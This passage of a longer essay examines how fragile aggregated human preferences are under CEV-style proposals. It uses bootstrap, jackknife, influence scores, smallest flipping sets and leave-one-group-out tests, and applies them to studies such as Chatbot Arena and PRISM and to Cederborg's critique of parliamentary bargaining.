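Statisticians who compare policies face a similar choice. To estimate how patients would do under each treatment rule, they fit predictive models, then calculate a score for every patient and rule. Some methods refit all the models for every redraw. Namkoong fits them once, on a separate part of the data, and redraws only the scores, which cut computing time by several orders of magnitude in simulations. This shortcut is valid because the scores are built so that small errors in the models hardly affect the averages. Nobody has shown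 that extrapolations are similarly insensitive to small model errors. The design might still be worth copying for the second situation, by developing the extrapolation method on one set of people and applying it to another, but it would not account for people influencing one another.

A practical compromise is to rerun the extrapolation on about 50 redraws, the number Efron used for part of the 1979 tests. That would take 50,000 extrapolations and would estimate the standard error to within about 10%. Fifty redraws would be far too few to measure a rare outcome, since one that occurs in 1.6% of redraws would turn up about once, but they would be enough to check the simpler method of redrawing existing results without rerunning the extrapolation. If the rerun means varied twice as much as the redrawn results, most of the variation would come from how the extrapolation responds to who is present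 or from chance in the run, and the simpler method's standard error would be far too small.

Reruns raise another difficulty if people influence one another. An ordinary redraw contains copies of some people, so three identical Bens might argue with Ana, which could not happen in a real sample. Drawing 500 of the 1,000 people without repeats avoids this. When preferences are fixed, the finite population correction implies that the mean of such a half-sample varies by the same 0.047 as an ordinary bootstrap mean, and each rerun simulates half as many people. But each person then reflects alongside 499 others instead of 999, which may itself change what they come to want.

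## How much depends on one person, or on a few?

Bootstrap redraws and half-samples change hundreds of people at once, so they can show that an outcome is unstable but not which people it depends on. Finding that out requires removing particular people and checking whether the outcome changes.

### Leaving out one person at a time

For a sample of *n* people, the jackknife takes *n* reruns, one without each person. If the outcome is a mean *θ* of preferences that programmers have already extrapolated, simple arithmetic replaces the reruns. Leaving out person *i*, whose extrapolated strength of preference is *e*ᵢ, changes the mean by

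*θ*₋ᵢ − *θ* = −(*e*ᵢ − *θ*) / (*n* − 1)

where *θ*₋ᵢ is the mean without that person. The mean moves away from the missing person's view, and it moves further if that view was unusual. In the invented population of 1,000:

| Person left out | Strength for X over Y | Mean without them | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Member of A | +1 | 0.0991 | −0.0009 |
| Member of B | −1 | 0.1011 | +0.0011 |
| Member of C | −2 | 0.1021 | +0.0021 |
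| Member of D | +4 | 0.0961 | −0.0039 |

A member of D moves the mean more than four times as far as a member of A does. But no single person comes close to changing the winner, and X wins all 1,000 reruns.

Statisticians also use the reruns to estimate a standard error:

standard error = √[ ((*n* − 1)/*n*) × Σ(*θ*₋ᵢ − *θ̄*)² ]

Here *θ̄* is the average of the *n* reruns. The formula adds up the squared changes instead of averaging them, as an ordinary variance would, because removing one person changes a mean far less than drawing a whole new sample does. For groups A to D it gives 0.047, the same as the bootstrap.

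The two methods give different results for medians. A designer might well prefer the median strength of preference to the mean, since a few extreme people can't move it far. Suppose 1,000 people, ranked by strength of preference, all have different strengths, so that the median lies halfway between the 500th and the 501st. Leaving out anyone from the lower half makes the 501st person the median, and leaving out anyone from the upper half makes it the 500th. The thousand reruns therefore give only two answers, and the jackknife's standard error depends only on the gap between these two people's strengths, which is mostly luck. In large samples from a smooth distribution, the jackknife's variance estimate averages twice the true variance, yet it is too small in about 63% of samples. Recruiting more people doesn't fix this, but leaving out many more people at a time does, as long as the number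 is well above √*n* (about 32 here), so half-samples are safe.

A jackknife of the winner is even less informative. All 1,000 reruns agree on X, which suggests no uncertainty at all.

### Influence

If people change one another's minds, a proper jackknife has to repeat the extrapolation for every person removed. For 1,000 people that means 999,000 extrapolations, or about 114 years at an hour each. Influence is a cheaper substitute. It measures how fast the outcome moves when one person's weight changes slightly:

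*ψ*ᵢ = ∂*θ*/∂*w*ᵢ, with everyone's weight at 1

Leaving someone out lowers that person's weight from 1 to 0, so the outcome should change by about −*ψ*ᵢ. For a mean, *ψ*ᵢ = (*e*ᵢ − *θ*)/*n*. A member of D has an influence of 3.9/1,000 = 0.0039. Leaving one out lowers the mean by 3.9/999, which is also 0.0039 to four decimal places.

The idea extends to any rule that looks for a balance point, meaning the value of *θ* at which Σ*w*ᵢ*g*(*e*ᵢ, *θ*) = 0. The function *g* describes how hard each person pulls on the answer. Then

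*ψ*ᵢ = −*g*(*e*ᵢ, *θ*) / Σⱼ*g*′(*e*ⱼ, *θ*)

where *g*′ is the derivative with respect to *θ*. In words, a person's influence is their pull divided by how strongly the whole population resists being moved. For the mean, *g* is *e*ᵢ − *θ*, which gives back the formula above. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020), in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric*, show that software can calculate these derivatives automatically for most of the standard methods in economics, after running the original analysis only once.

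It is less clear that influence makes sense for the extrapolation stage. We can count a finished preference at 99% of its weight, but it is hard to say what it would mean for 99% of Ben to argue with Ana. He might take part in 99% of the simulated conversations. Even then, for influence to make sense, the outcome would have to change smoothly with his share, and a person who changes their mind after one decisive argument does so abruptly.

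### The fewest people who could reverse the outcome

No single person decides between X and Y, but a small group can. Each member of D contributes +4 to a total of +100. Removing 25 of them produces a tie, and removing 26 leaves a total of −4, so Y wins. Those 26 people, 2.6% of the population, are the smallest flipping set. Under a majority vote, X leads 550 to 450 and each removal reduces that lead by only one vote, so reversing the outcome takes 101 removals.

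The 2.6% is the share of people someone would have to remove to reverse the outcome, if they chose the people whose removal would reduce X's lead the most. It isn't comparable to the bootstrap's 1.6%, which is the share of random redraws that reverse the outcome. Removing 26 people at random would typically move the mean by less than 0.008, too little to erase X's lead of 0.10. Removing 500 people at random would reverse the outcome only about 1.6% of the time.

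A larger sample also affects the two figures differently. With 10,000 people in the same proportions, X would lead by almost seven standard errors and practically never lose a redraw. But removing 251 members of D, or 2.5% of everyone, would still make Y win. With eight billion people, slightly more than 200 million would have to be removed. The smallest flipping set is therefore still informative when the starting population is all of humanity and there is no sampling error.

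### Score, sort, drop, refit

In this example anyone can see whom to remove. In general, finding the smallest flipping set means trying every possible set, and the number of sets is enormous. Broderick and colleagues calculate that checking every group of four in a dataset of 400 would take more than 33 years at one second per check. Their alternative, the Approximate Maximum Influence Perturbation, has four steps:

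1. Score. Run the analysis once with everyone included, and calculate each person's influence on the winning margin.
2. Sort. List people in order, starting with those who support the result most.
3. Drop. Go down the list, adding up the scores, until the predicted loss is larger than the margin. In the example, 0.10 / 0.0039 is 25.6, so the prediction is 26 people.
4. Refit. Run the analysis again without those people, and see whether the outcome really changes.

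The refit means that a reversal found this way is always real. It doesn't guarantee that a smaller set wouldn't also work.

The prediction in step 3 gets worse as the set of removed people grows, because everyone who remains counts for slightly more after each removal. If we score the majority vote as +1 for X and −1 for Y, the method predicts that 112 removals are necessary, but 101 are enough. Shiffman, Giordano and Broderick (2023), in *Could dropping a few cells change the takeaways from differential expression?*, point out that this matters little in practice, because by the time the approximation breaks down, the set is too large for anyone to call the result fragile.

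Broderick and colleagues applied the method to published economics studies. One was a randomised trial in Mexico that offered small loans to some of about 16,500 households. The estimated effect on business profit was a loss of $4.55 every two weeks, adjusted for purchasing power. One household had an influence score of 4.95, which meant that removing it should raise the estimate by $4.95. Removing it changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40, exactly as predicted. Removing 15 households changed the estimate to a statistically significant gain of $7.03.

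The original estimate in that example had a standard error of $5.88, so its sign was already unreliable. A study of Medicaid, the American health insurance programme for people on low incomes, is more worrying. Its estimates were precise, yet removing less than 1% of the data reversed the sign of some effects on health. Other results in the same set of papers held up when 5% or even 10% of the data was removed.

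The difference comes mainly from the ratio of signal to noise. The signal is the change that would reverse the conclusion, here 0.10. For a mean, the noise is the standard deviation of preferences, here 1.48, so the ratio is 0.068. The standard error is this noise divided by √*n*, so it shrinks as the sample grows, while the ratio stays the same. According to the approximation, dropping a fraction *α* of people can reverse the result only if the ratio is at most √(*α*(1 − *α*)). With a ratio of 0.068, reversing the result requires dropping at least about 0.5% of people, whatever the population's size.

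Groups A to D are well above the floor, because each member of D contributes only a modest part of the total. But suppose five people favoured X at +21 and the other 995 leaned towards Y at −0.005. The mean would still be +0.10, but removing those five people would reverse the outcome. The standard error would not reveal this dependence on a few people, because it would still be 0.047.

### People who mask one another

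When the outcome is a mean of finished preferences, sorting finds the smallest flipping set, because each removal subtracts from the total. Sorting can fail for other analyses, such as linear regression, which fits a straight line through data. Huang, Burt and colleagues (2024), in *Approximations to worst-case data dropping*, found realistic regression cases in which removing a few points could reverse the result, but the scores failed to identify those points. In some of these cases, several unusual points sat close together. Removing any one of them barely moved the line, because the others held it in place, so each had a low score.

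They recommend a greedy method, which removes the single point whose absence changes the result most, refits, recalculates each remaining point's effect, and repeats. Once the first of the clustered points is gone, the recalculation shows how much the others matter. This was the only method they tried that passed all their tests.

The greedy method could also fail if people persuade one another during the extrapolation. Suppose 60 members of group A come to favour X only because of an argument that both Ben and Carla make. Ben and Carla also belong to A, and hearing the argument from either is enough. Removing just one of them lowers the total from 100 to 99. If both are removed, the 60 never hear the argument and end up at −1 instead of +1. The total falls to −22, and Y wins under the mean and under a majority vote.

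The smallest flipping set is now two people. A greedy search wouldn't find it, because at every step a member of D looks four times as important as Ben. The search would remove 26 members of D and stop.

Rerunning the extrapolation on random halves of the population is a better way to notice the problem. About a quarter of those halves would contain neither Ben nor Carla. The means from the reruns would then vary about one and a half times as much as means calculated from the finished preferences. Fifty reruns would be enough to detect this difference, but identifying Ben and Carla would still require knowing who persuaded whom.

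### Two votes out of 57,477

The best-documented case of human preferences producing a fragile outcome is the ranking of chatbots. On the website Chatbot Arena, a user asks a question, sees answers from two unnamed language models and votes for the better one. A statistical model then gives each chatbot a score, chosen so that the difference between two scores predicts how often one beats the other. Huang, Shen and colleagues applied the four steps to past votes from this site, from three related sites and from MT-bench, a set of 80 carefully designed questions:

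| Ranking | Human votes | Removals that change first place | Removals that change first place when it rests on bootstrap intervals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 29 (0.05%) |
| Vision Arena | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 125 (0.4%) |
| Webdev Arena | 10,501 | 18 (0.2%) | 160 (1.5%) |
| Search Arena | 24,469 | 61 (0.2%) | 25 (0.1%) |
| MT-bench | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 92 (2.7%) |

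On Chatbot Arena, removing two votes swapped the top two models, both versions of OpenAI's GPT-4. In both votes, a user had preferred a much weaker model's answer to GPT-4's. A newer model, GPT-5.1, judged GPT-4's answer clearly better each time. MT-bench's ranking was far more robust to removing votes, possibly because its questions were designed to separate the models and most of its voters were graduate students.

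The last column uses a more cautious ranking, which places one model below another only if their bootstrap intervals don't overlap, so several models can share first place. This usually made the top of the ranking harder to change, but on three of the five sites, changing it still took less than 0.5% of the votes. On Search Arena it took fewer votes than with the less cautious ranking, probably because any model joining or leaving the shared first place counts as a change.

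Removing votes at random had much less effect. The researchers removed a random 1% of the votes, 100 times for each ranking. The leader on Chatbot Arena stayed the same in 77 of the 100 trials, even though each trial removed about 575 votes. The leader of every other ranking stayed the same in all 100 trials.

These are counts of votes, and one person may have cast many of them, so measuring how much depends on one person would require removing all of that person's votes together. The results describe old datasets with old models, so today's rankings may be more or less fragile. Because influential votes can hide one another's effects, the smallest sets of votes that would flip the rankings may be smaller than the table suggests, even for MT-bench.

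A leaderboard's managers might reasonably inspect two odd votes and discard them as mistakes. But in the example, the strong preferences of D's members are what they would want after learning and reflecting. Their high influence is therefore no reason to remove them, though it may be a reason to check their extrapolations first.

### What one person's presence costs another

So far the outcome has been a winner or a mean. We might also ask how much better or worse off each person is because someone else took part. Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, call this the participation externality. For the effect of person *n* on person *m*, they define it as

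Γₙ,ₘ = *U*ₘ(trained on everyone) − *U*ₘ(trained on everyone except *n*)

*U*ₘ is the welfare that person *m* gets from an AI system's choices, compared with random choices. If Γₙ,ₘ is negative, *m* would have been better off if *n* had not taken part. Calculating Γₙ,ₘ for every pair is a jackknife that records the result separately for every other person, so 1,000 people produce nearly a million numbers. The paper also has a counterpart to influence, which measures what happens when one source of training data gets slightly more weight.

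Wojtowicz and colleagues calculated welfare under several ways of combining people's preferences, using four existing datasets:

- choices about which patient should receive a kidney
- choices by 19 people involved with a food charity about where donations should go
- Moral Machine, in which people decide whom a self-driving car should save
- Community Alignment, in which people from five countries choose between chatbot answers

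The researchers used the 2,387 people in Community Alignment who had made at least 20 choices. When the system maximised total welfare, some of them ended up worse off than if it had chosen at random. The researchers then added harm limits, which forbid choosing any system that pushes someone's welfare below a fixed floor. The limits protected everyone, but average welfare fell.

Most of that loss came from a small number of people whose limits were binding, meaning that the system would have pushed them below their floor without those limits. Removing such a person from the data also removes their limit, which lets the system serve everyone else much better. The same pattern appeared when each person's floor allowed them to lose at most 5% of their maximum possible gain.

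This concentration is partly a result of the mathematics. The researchers described each person's preferences with 15 numbers, and in a space of 15 dimensions, at most 15 binding limits generally determine the best permitted system. Only a few people could therefore have been decisive, however many took part. Describing preferences with more numbers would allow more people to be decisive.

The decisive people are also hard to identify, because most participants hadn't answered enough questions. When the researchers split each person's choices into two random halves and calculated the externalities from each half, without harm limits, the two sets of results correlated at 0.90 for kidneys but only 0.39 for Community Alignment and 0.08 for Moral Machine.

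The finding bears on CEV because the power to block a shared wish works much like a harm limit. Suppose one more person, Eve, joins groups A to D with a strength of −10, and any objection that strong blocks a policy. X would still win under the mean, with a total of +90, but Eve blocks it. The smallest flipping set is now one person, and the jackknife detects her. If a second person objects just as strongly, removing either one doesn't change the result, because the other still blocks X. Each then has a participation externality of zero, so the jackknife detects nobody.

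A result that depends on one person isn't necessarily a fault here, since a rule that protects individuals is supposed to let one person change the result. The jackknife can show that X failed because of Eve, but it can't show whether the rule should give her that power.

### Is this just another way to say that the contest was close?

One could object that every close contest is fragile, so the test only measures how close the result was. If 50.1% of a million voters choose yes, removing 2,001 yes voters reverses the result, but nobody thinks the referendum was defective.

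The objection is correct for a majority vote with fixed preferences. The smallest flipping set always has one more person than the lead, so its size can be calculated from the vote count. For a mean, the size also depends on how the support is distributed. The population with five people at +21 has the same mean as groups A to D but is about five times as fragile.

In the chatbot rankings, closeness seems to explain much of the fragility but not all of it. When Huang, Shen and colleagues deleted every contest involving Chatbot Arena's second-placed model, changing the leader required removing 38 votes instead of two. When they deleted the second to fifth models, it required removing 63, which is far more than two but still only about 0.1% of the original votes. Basketball rankings were also fragile, since removing 17 of 109,892 professional games changed which team ranked first.

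The test is useful even if it only reveals a close contest. If 26 people in 1,000 could reverse the finding that humanity's extrapolated wishes favour X, then agreement on X is thin, even though announcing the finding would make it sound broad. Broderick and colleagues don't recommend discarding fragile results in economics, but they would be more hesitant to apply them to populations that differ slightly from the one studied.

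Still, removing enough people can change any result, so the count needs a comparison, such as the number of people a project may have failed to recruit. The 26 people removed are 2.6% of everyone but 52% of group D. A project that lost 26 people for unrelated reasons would be very unlikely to lose that many from one small group. But the tied pool from earlier, in which D is half as large, is missing only 25 of D's members.

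Someone could also manipulate the result deliberately. Changing a person's mind can be twice as effective as removing them, because it takes a supporter from one side and adds one to the other. Moving 13 members of D from +4 to −4 would be enough to make Y win, compared with 51 converts under a majority vote. Anyone who knew which 13 people to influence, and could do so before the extrapolation began, would therefore have a realistic chance of choosing the policy if the change survived reflection. Adding people works too. Huang, Shen and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a few hundred rigged votes, among 1.7 million, significantly changed the top of Chatbot Arena's ranking.

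## What changes when a whole group is left out?

A real project is unlikely to lose exactly the 26 people whose absence would hurt X most. It could easily miss a whole group, because its recruiters don't speak the right language, say, or because members of some religion refuse to take part. The leave-one-group-out test measures how much that would matter:

1. List the groups before looking at any outcome.
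2. Remove everyone in one group, then rerun the extrapolation and the aggregation on the people who remain.
3. Record the winner, the margin, and how well the new outcome suits the missing group.
4. Put the group back and repeat with the next one.

This takes only one rerun per group. At an hour of computing per person, testing groups A to D would take about four months, compared with 114 years for a full jackknife. If the extrapolated preferences are already known and fixed, it takes only a few sums:

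| Group left out | People remaining | Total | Mean | Winner under the mean | X's share of the votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | +100 | +0.10 | X | 55.0% |
| A | 500 | −400 | −0.80 | Y | 10.0% |
| B | 700 | +400 | +0.57 | X | 78.6% |
| C | 850 | +400 | +0.47 | X | 64.7% |
| D | 950 | −100 | −0.11 | Y | 52.6% |

Leaving out group A reverses the outcome under both rules, but leaving out D, the smallest group, reverses it only under the mean. Leaving out B or C widens X's lead because both groups prefer Y.

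### Allowing for size

If group *g* contains *n*g of the *n* people, and its average strength of preference is *ē*g, leaving it out changes the mean by

*θ*₋g − *θ* = −(*ē*g − *θ*) × *n*g / (*n* − *n*g)

The first factor is how far the group's views are from the overall mean, and the second depends only on the group's size. D's views are 3.9 from the mean and A's are 0.9 from it. But leaving out A moves the mean by 0.90, while leaving out D moves it by 0.21, because the size factor is 1 for A and about 0.05 for D.

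A fairer comparison is with random groups of the same size. Leaving out 500 random people typically moves the mean by 0.047, and leaving out 50 moves it by 0.011. A and D each move it about 19 times as far as a random group of its own size, so A's larger effect comes entirely from its size. The effect is still real, since a project that missed half the population would get a different answer. But if researchers rank groups by effect, the biggest will tend to come first even when their views are fairly ordinary.

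### Which groups?

Groups A to D are unrealistically simple, because everyone in a group wants the same thing equally strongly. Researchers usually have to define groups by attributes such as age or country, and people who share an attribute disagree. Suppose C and D live in the same region, and the researchers leave out the whole region. The mean rises to +0.25 and X still wins, because C's total of −300 outweighs D's +200. The researchers would not see from this result that leaving out D alone would reverse the outcome.

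Removing one group at a time can also miss a group's influence. If either of two groups is enough to produce a result, as when two people can each block a proposal, removing just one leaves the result unchanged. Removing groups in pairs would reveal this, but 22 groups make 231 pairs to test.

A different problem arises when groups overlap. If every member of D is under 35 and lives in a city, leaving out young people and leaving out city-dwellers might both reverse the outcome. The same 50 people could be responsible for both reversals, so these shouldn't be counted as separate findings. Researchers could check by separately removing young city-dwellers, other young people and other city-dwellers. This soon becomes impractical as attributes are added, since 15 yes-or-no attributes make 32,768 combinations, and a sample of 50,000 would average fewer than two people in each.

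With enough groups to choose from, someone can nearly always find one whose absence reverses a close result, so researchers should list the groups they will leave out before they see any results.

A survey can help researchers decide which attributes belong on it. Wightman and colleagues took 47 questions from the European Social Survey, on subjects ranging from trust to climate change, and put them to ten language models 20 times each. They compared each model's most common answer with each respondent's, using the 39 questions that every model answered. The alignment score is 1 minus the distance between the two answers, as a fraction of the length of the scale, averaged over the questions. Some groups were much closer to the models than others:

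| Closer to the models | Further from the models | Gap in average score |
|---|---|---|
| Swedes | Bulgarians | 0.090 |
| Protestants | Muslims and Eastern Orthodox Christians | 0.051 |
| People most comfortable on their household income | People least comfortable on it | 0.039 |
| Women | Men | 0.010 |

Differences between countries barely shrank when the researchers reweighted every country's respondents to match the social mix of the whole survey, so who lives in each country explains little of them. For Claude Opus 4.6, the standard deviation of the country averages fell only from 0.0315 to 0.0294. Country and social attributes together predicted between 28% and 43% of the variation in individual scores, depending on the model. A method that allowed for special combinations of attributes predicted only slightly better, because the effects of the attributes mostly added together. At least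 in Europe, this makes 32,768 combinations easier to handle, since their effects can mostly be estimated from the individual attributes.

How much country explains also depends on the questions. For most of the models, it explained much less on 21 questions about abstract personal values. Researchers asking about policy may therefore need to test leaving out countries, while those asking about basic values may learn more from leaving out religious or income groups.

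These scores measure how far people's answers are from a model's, not from one another's. If a model answers 3 on a five-point scale, a group that answers 1 and a group that answers 5 get identical scores. A gap in scores is therefore evidence that two groups differ, but equal scores are weak evidence that they agree.

### PRISM's seven panels

The most direct study of exclusion is *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues, 2024), though the chatbots it used are now long out of date. The researchers recruited 1,500 people born in 75 countries and had them talk to 21 language models in late 2023. They encouraged participants to raise their values and controversial subjects. Participants wrote their own prompts and rated answers from up to four models on a scale from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The dataset contains 8,011 conversations and links each rating to a detailed profile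 of the participant. It includes samples of about 300 people each from the United Kingdom and the United States that roughly match the census on age, ethnicity and gender.

In one experiment, the researchers drew 100 participants at random, ranked the models by those people's ratings, and repeated this 1,000 times. Samples of that size were barely enough to separate the top ten models. When the researchers ranked the models separately for each region and compared the results with the overall ranking, Google's PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a small Llama model fell seven places in Asia, and a small Mistral model rose seven in Africa.

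Those regional rankings keep one group and drop everyone else, which is much more drastic than leaving one group out. The groups are also small, with only 60 participants listed under Asia and 118 under Africa. If random panels of 100 disagree so much, chance probably accounts for part of a seven-place move in a ranking based on 60 people. Ranking the models for random groups of 60 would show how much of the move chance could explain.

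In another experiment, small panels chose a model for everybody. The researchers formed the panels in seven ways. Four types had 10, 20, 50 or 100 people drawn from a whole national sample, and the other three had 100 people who were all men, all white, or all aged 45 and over. Each panel picked the model it rated highest on average. The researchers then calculated how that model was rated by the whole national sample, women and non-binary people, non-white people, and people under 45.

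Small panels were more likely to pick a model that the population liked less. Panels of American men also did worse for the population than mixed panels of the same size. Panels of 100 white people, however, appeared to do better for the American population as a whole than representative panels did, while leaving non-white people worse off. This is possible because white people are the majority. If a choice raises the ratings of 70% of people by two points and lowers those of the other 30% by three, the average still rises by half a point, so excluding the minority would look like an improvement to anyone who checked only the average.

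No model pleased everyone, whoever picked it. Even the best American choice won only 45% of the time when participants saw it beside other models. The British results were similar.

Kirk and colleagues acknowledge several limits. Their samples could match the population on age and ethnicity and still differ from it in ways nobody recorded. Panels with the same tastes might also have chosen differently because they talked about different subjects. And the panels only chose among existing models. The researchers think the ideal experiment would train a new model on each panel's feedback and test how well it served everyone else.

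### Larger groups and newly trained models

In a larger study, *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026) asked 23,404 people in the United Kingdom and the United States to compare 28 more recent models. They dealt with the problem of small groups by collecting at least 1,848 comparisons for each of 22 groups, defined by country together with age, ethnicity or politics. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro was first overall with a probability of 95.6%, but Americans under 35 put Mistral's Magistral Medium first. Americans over 54 put Magistral Medium fifth, and in Britain it fell from second in the younger group to tenth in the older one.

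Because participants belonged to several groups at once, Petrova and colleagues fitted one statistical model with a separate adjustment for each age, ethnic and political group. If young people like a chatbot, and Democrats in the sample tend to be young, the model can attribute the pattern to age rather than politics. This works if the groups' effects can be added together, as they mostly could in the European survey.

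The size problem remains in later uses of the data. *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) analyses a part of the data in which one ethnic group cast 14,266 votes and another cast 1,392. Leaving out the group with more votes would probably change the ranking more, even if its tastes were no more unusual than the other group's.

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, came close to PRISM's ideal experiment. They asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender, then trained separate versions of seven fairly small models, each on one group's feedback. The groups in each comparison supplied the same number of ratings, so the amount of feedback did not affect the results. Models trained on liberals' feedback scored 5.0 percentage points higher for emotional awareness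 than those trained on conservatives' feedback. Models trained on White participants' feedback scored 4.7 points higher on the same measure than those trained on Black participants' feedback. Toxicity scores were 3.4 points better for models trained on women's feedback than for those trained on men's.

How the researchers handled disagreement made a larger difference. Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than taking a majority vote on each answer. Members of the same group also disagreed a lot, with agreement on toxicity between 0.33 and 0.44 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. The experiment is good evidence that the choice of group changes how a model behaves, but toxicity and emotional awareness scores don't measure how much the excluded group would mind.

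In *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026), 530 of the original PRISM participants returned after two years to compare a model trained on everyone's pooled preferences with one adapted to each person. They preferred both to a generic model, and preferred the adapted model only slightly to the pooled one. So pooling may disadvantage individuals less than the regional rankings suggest. However, all 530 had contributed to the pool. A real leave-one-group-out test would retrain the model without one region's ratings, then ask people from that region to judge it.

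### Would everyone else protect them?

Arbital's argument that mammals don't need a place in the starting population, because people will protect them if they would care about them on reflection, could apply to any missing group. To test it, remove the group and measure how its members fare:

loss to *g* = *U*g(outcome with everyone) − *U*g(outcome without *g*)

*U*g is the average welfare of the group's members. If the rest of the population protects them fully, the loss is zero.

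In the invented population, if X is worth each person's strength of preference and Y is worth zero, each member of D loses 4 when D is left out, and each member of A loses 1 when A is left out. B and C lose nothing when left out, but only because X, which they oppose, wins either way. A loss of zero can therefore mean either that a group is safe without a vote or that its vote would not change the result, so researchers need to report the group's welfare as well as its loss.

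With fixed preferences, a group can't gain from its own absence under the mean, because the mean moves away from its views. Any protection has to come from other people's concern. Suppose that, on reflection, everyone in A, B and C would add to their own preference a fraction *c* of what the average member of D wants. Each then leans towards X by an extra 4*c*, and X wins without D if

950 × 4*c* > 100

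This requires *c* to be just over 2.6%, which is very little concern for another person. If only members of A cared about D's wishes, their *c* would have to be just over 5%. Equally slight hostility could also change the result. If everyone in the other groups gave D's wishes a negative weight of just over 2.6%, Y would win even with D taking part.

Strong concern among a few people can also be enough to protect a group that is left out. If 17 members of A came to favour X at +7 instead of +1 out of concern for D, X would win without D. Similarly, Arbital predicts that few people would gain much from hurting animals after superintelligence, so a small, strongly opposed minority should be able to prevent it. The animals' safety would then depend on whether that minority is in the starting population, so a careful test would leave out the minority too.

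Arbital's argument also depends on how a group is left out. It is much stronger if the group's members lose only their votes, because everyone else can still learn about them and hear their arguments during the extrapolation. If the simulation leaves them out altogether, the others may never find out what the group's members want, and even kind people would protect them badly.

PRISM's white panels left non-white people worse off, but the panelists were rating answers for themselves, without reflecting on anyone else's needs, so the result doesn't settle the question. A closer test would tell a panel what the missing group wanted, give it time to think, and ask it to choose for everyone. If the missing group then lost less, that would support Arbital's view.

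A project might also use AI to stand in for missing people, but this doesn't work well yet. Chatbot developers often use reward models, which predict which answers people will prefer. *Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) found that these models matched the opinions of several demographic groups poorly, and that prompting them to represent a particular group wasn't enough to fix this. In the PRISM follow-up, researchers had GPT-4o play each returning participant. It reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements far less well than people's own repeated answers did. The simulated people also resembled one another much more than the real ones did. A simulated group could therefore pass a leave-one-group-out test because it had lost most of what made the real group different.

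### When a small group decides

CEV is meant to heed small groups with strong objections. Yudkowsky writes that it should be "conservative about saying 'yes,' and listen carefully for 'no.'" Arbital suggests doing this with a parliament, an idea taken from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's proposal for weighing rival ethical theories. Each person has a delegate with limited influence, and a delegate who cares intensely about one decision can use most of that influence on it.

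In Bostrom's version, delegates bargain as if each of them had an equal chance of becoming dictator. This stops a bare majority from ignoring everyone else. But Thomas Cederborg noticed that it also gives enormous power to anyone who sincerely wants to hurt people. Cederborg (2023), in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, imagines a few fanatics who want an AI to punish all heretics as severely as possible.

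Yudkowsky later put numbers on a similar case. Suppose 1% of people would create hell for everyone else. The other 99% value a wonderful future at +1, nothing at all at 0 and hell at −100. If the delegates bargain as if a random person will decide, each of the 99% expects

0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

Getting nothing is better than hell, so the hostile 1% can demand the entire future in exchange for not creating it. A smaller group can do the same with a worse threat. For a fraction *p* of the population, the threatened harm must be about (1 − *p*)/*p* times as bad as the best future is good, or roughly a million times for one person in a million. Cederborg argues that a clever AI could always think of something bad enough. The heretics would then accept a terrible but lesser punishment to avoid the worst one.

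A leave-one-group-out test would detect a single hostile group of 1% with enough power to demand everything, because removing that group restores everyone else's future. The test could miss the problem if there were two such groups, since removing either would leave the other with enough power to make the same demand.

Yudkowsky agreed with the objection in a 2023 note on Arbital's page, calling it more than sufficient reason not to start the bargaining from a random dictator. He added that anyone who can't reliably see the problem, possibly including himself, isn't reliably smart enough to implement CEV, and that people of ordinary human intelligence probably shouldn't have been trying anyway.

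Without the random dictator, a 51% majority who agree on everything could do whatever they liked to the other 49%, even if they barely cared about it, as Cederborg (2025) points out in *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*. Adding up everyone's preferences, after rescaling them to have equal variance, may be worse still. If Bob wants exactly one of *N* possible futures and finds all the others equally worthless, rescaling makes his favourite worth about √*N* more than any other future. Someone who likes half the futures and dislikes the rest has a gap of only 2. With 10²² possible futures, Bob's gap is 100 billion, while eight billion such people together have 16 billion, so Bob gets his favourite future, whatever it is.

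Cederborg's proposed fix is to ignore preferences about a person unless they express concern for that person's well-being or the person would approve of counting those preferences. This removes the fanatics' threat and gives people some control over how others' wishes affect them. But it depends heavily on what counts as concern. A fanatic who thinks suffering saves heretics' souls would say that punishing them is for their own good, and extrapolation would have to correct that belief before the rule could work.

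Yudkowsky's preference for "no" over "yes" would also help, because almost everyone would object to creating hell. But a hostile group could still block things that other people need, and demand something in return for withdrawing its objections.

### If most people turn out to be selfish

In 2004, Yudkowsky considered the opposite worry, that the large group is the dangerous one. Suppose only 20% of people would care about fairness after extrapolation. The other 80% wouldn't vote for their own misery, but they might let anyone with enough computing power create innocent minds and torture them. They might also rewrite the procedure to exclude the 20%.

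A leave-one-group-out test that recorded only the winner would miss the harm here, because the 80% win with or without the 20%. The harm would show up only in a measure of welfare that included the created minds, who aren't in the starting population.

Yudkowsky doubted that most people have no wish to be better, but he called his own reasoning on this "worthless". *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad* argues that being a dictator or a scammer doesn't make someone so bad at reflection that their extrapolated values would be worse than those of a random non-human mammal. This offers limited reassurance, because the bar is low and the essay allows that people may diverge radically as they reflect.

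In 2004, Yudkowsky refused to build rights into the procedure as protection against a selfish majority, because then the programmers would be deciding for humanity. The programmers could switch the AI off, or appoint a "Last Judge" to approve or reject the outcome, but they couldn't steer it. If the judge rejected the outcome, they could try again from a different starting point, such as an idealised human or an imaginary civilisation of unusually nice people.

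Arbital later added a retry to the design, for a case in which 90% of people are selfish enough to outvote even a strongly opposed minority. If the contributors veto the first outcome, the fallback is the second run described earlier, which leaves out the wishes that would disregard others. Arbital describes this as poetic justice, because people who think it is fine to act without regard for others can hardly complain when others do the same to them.

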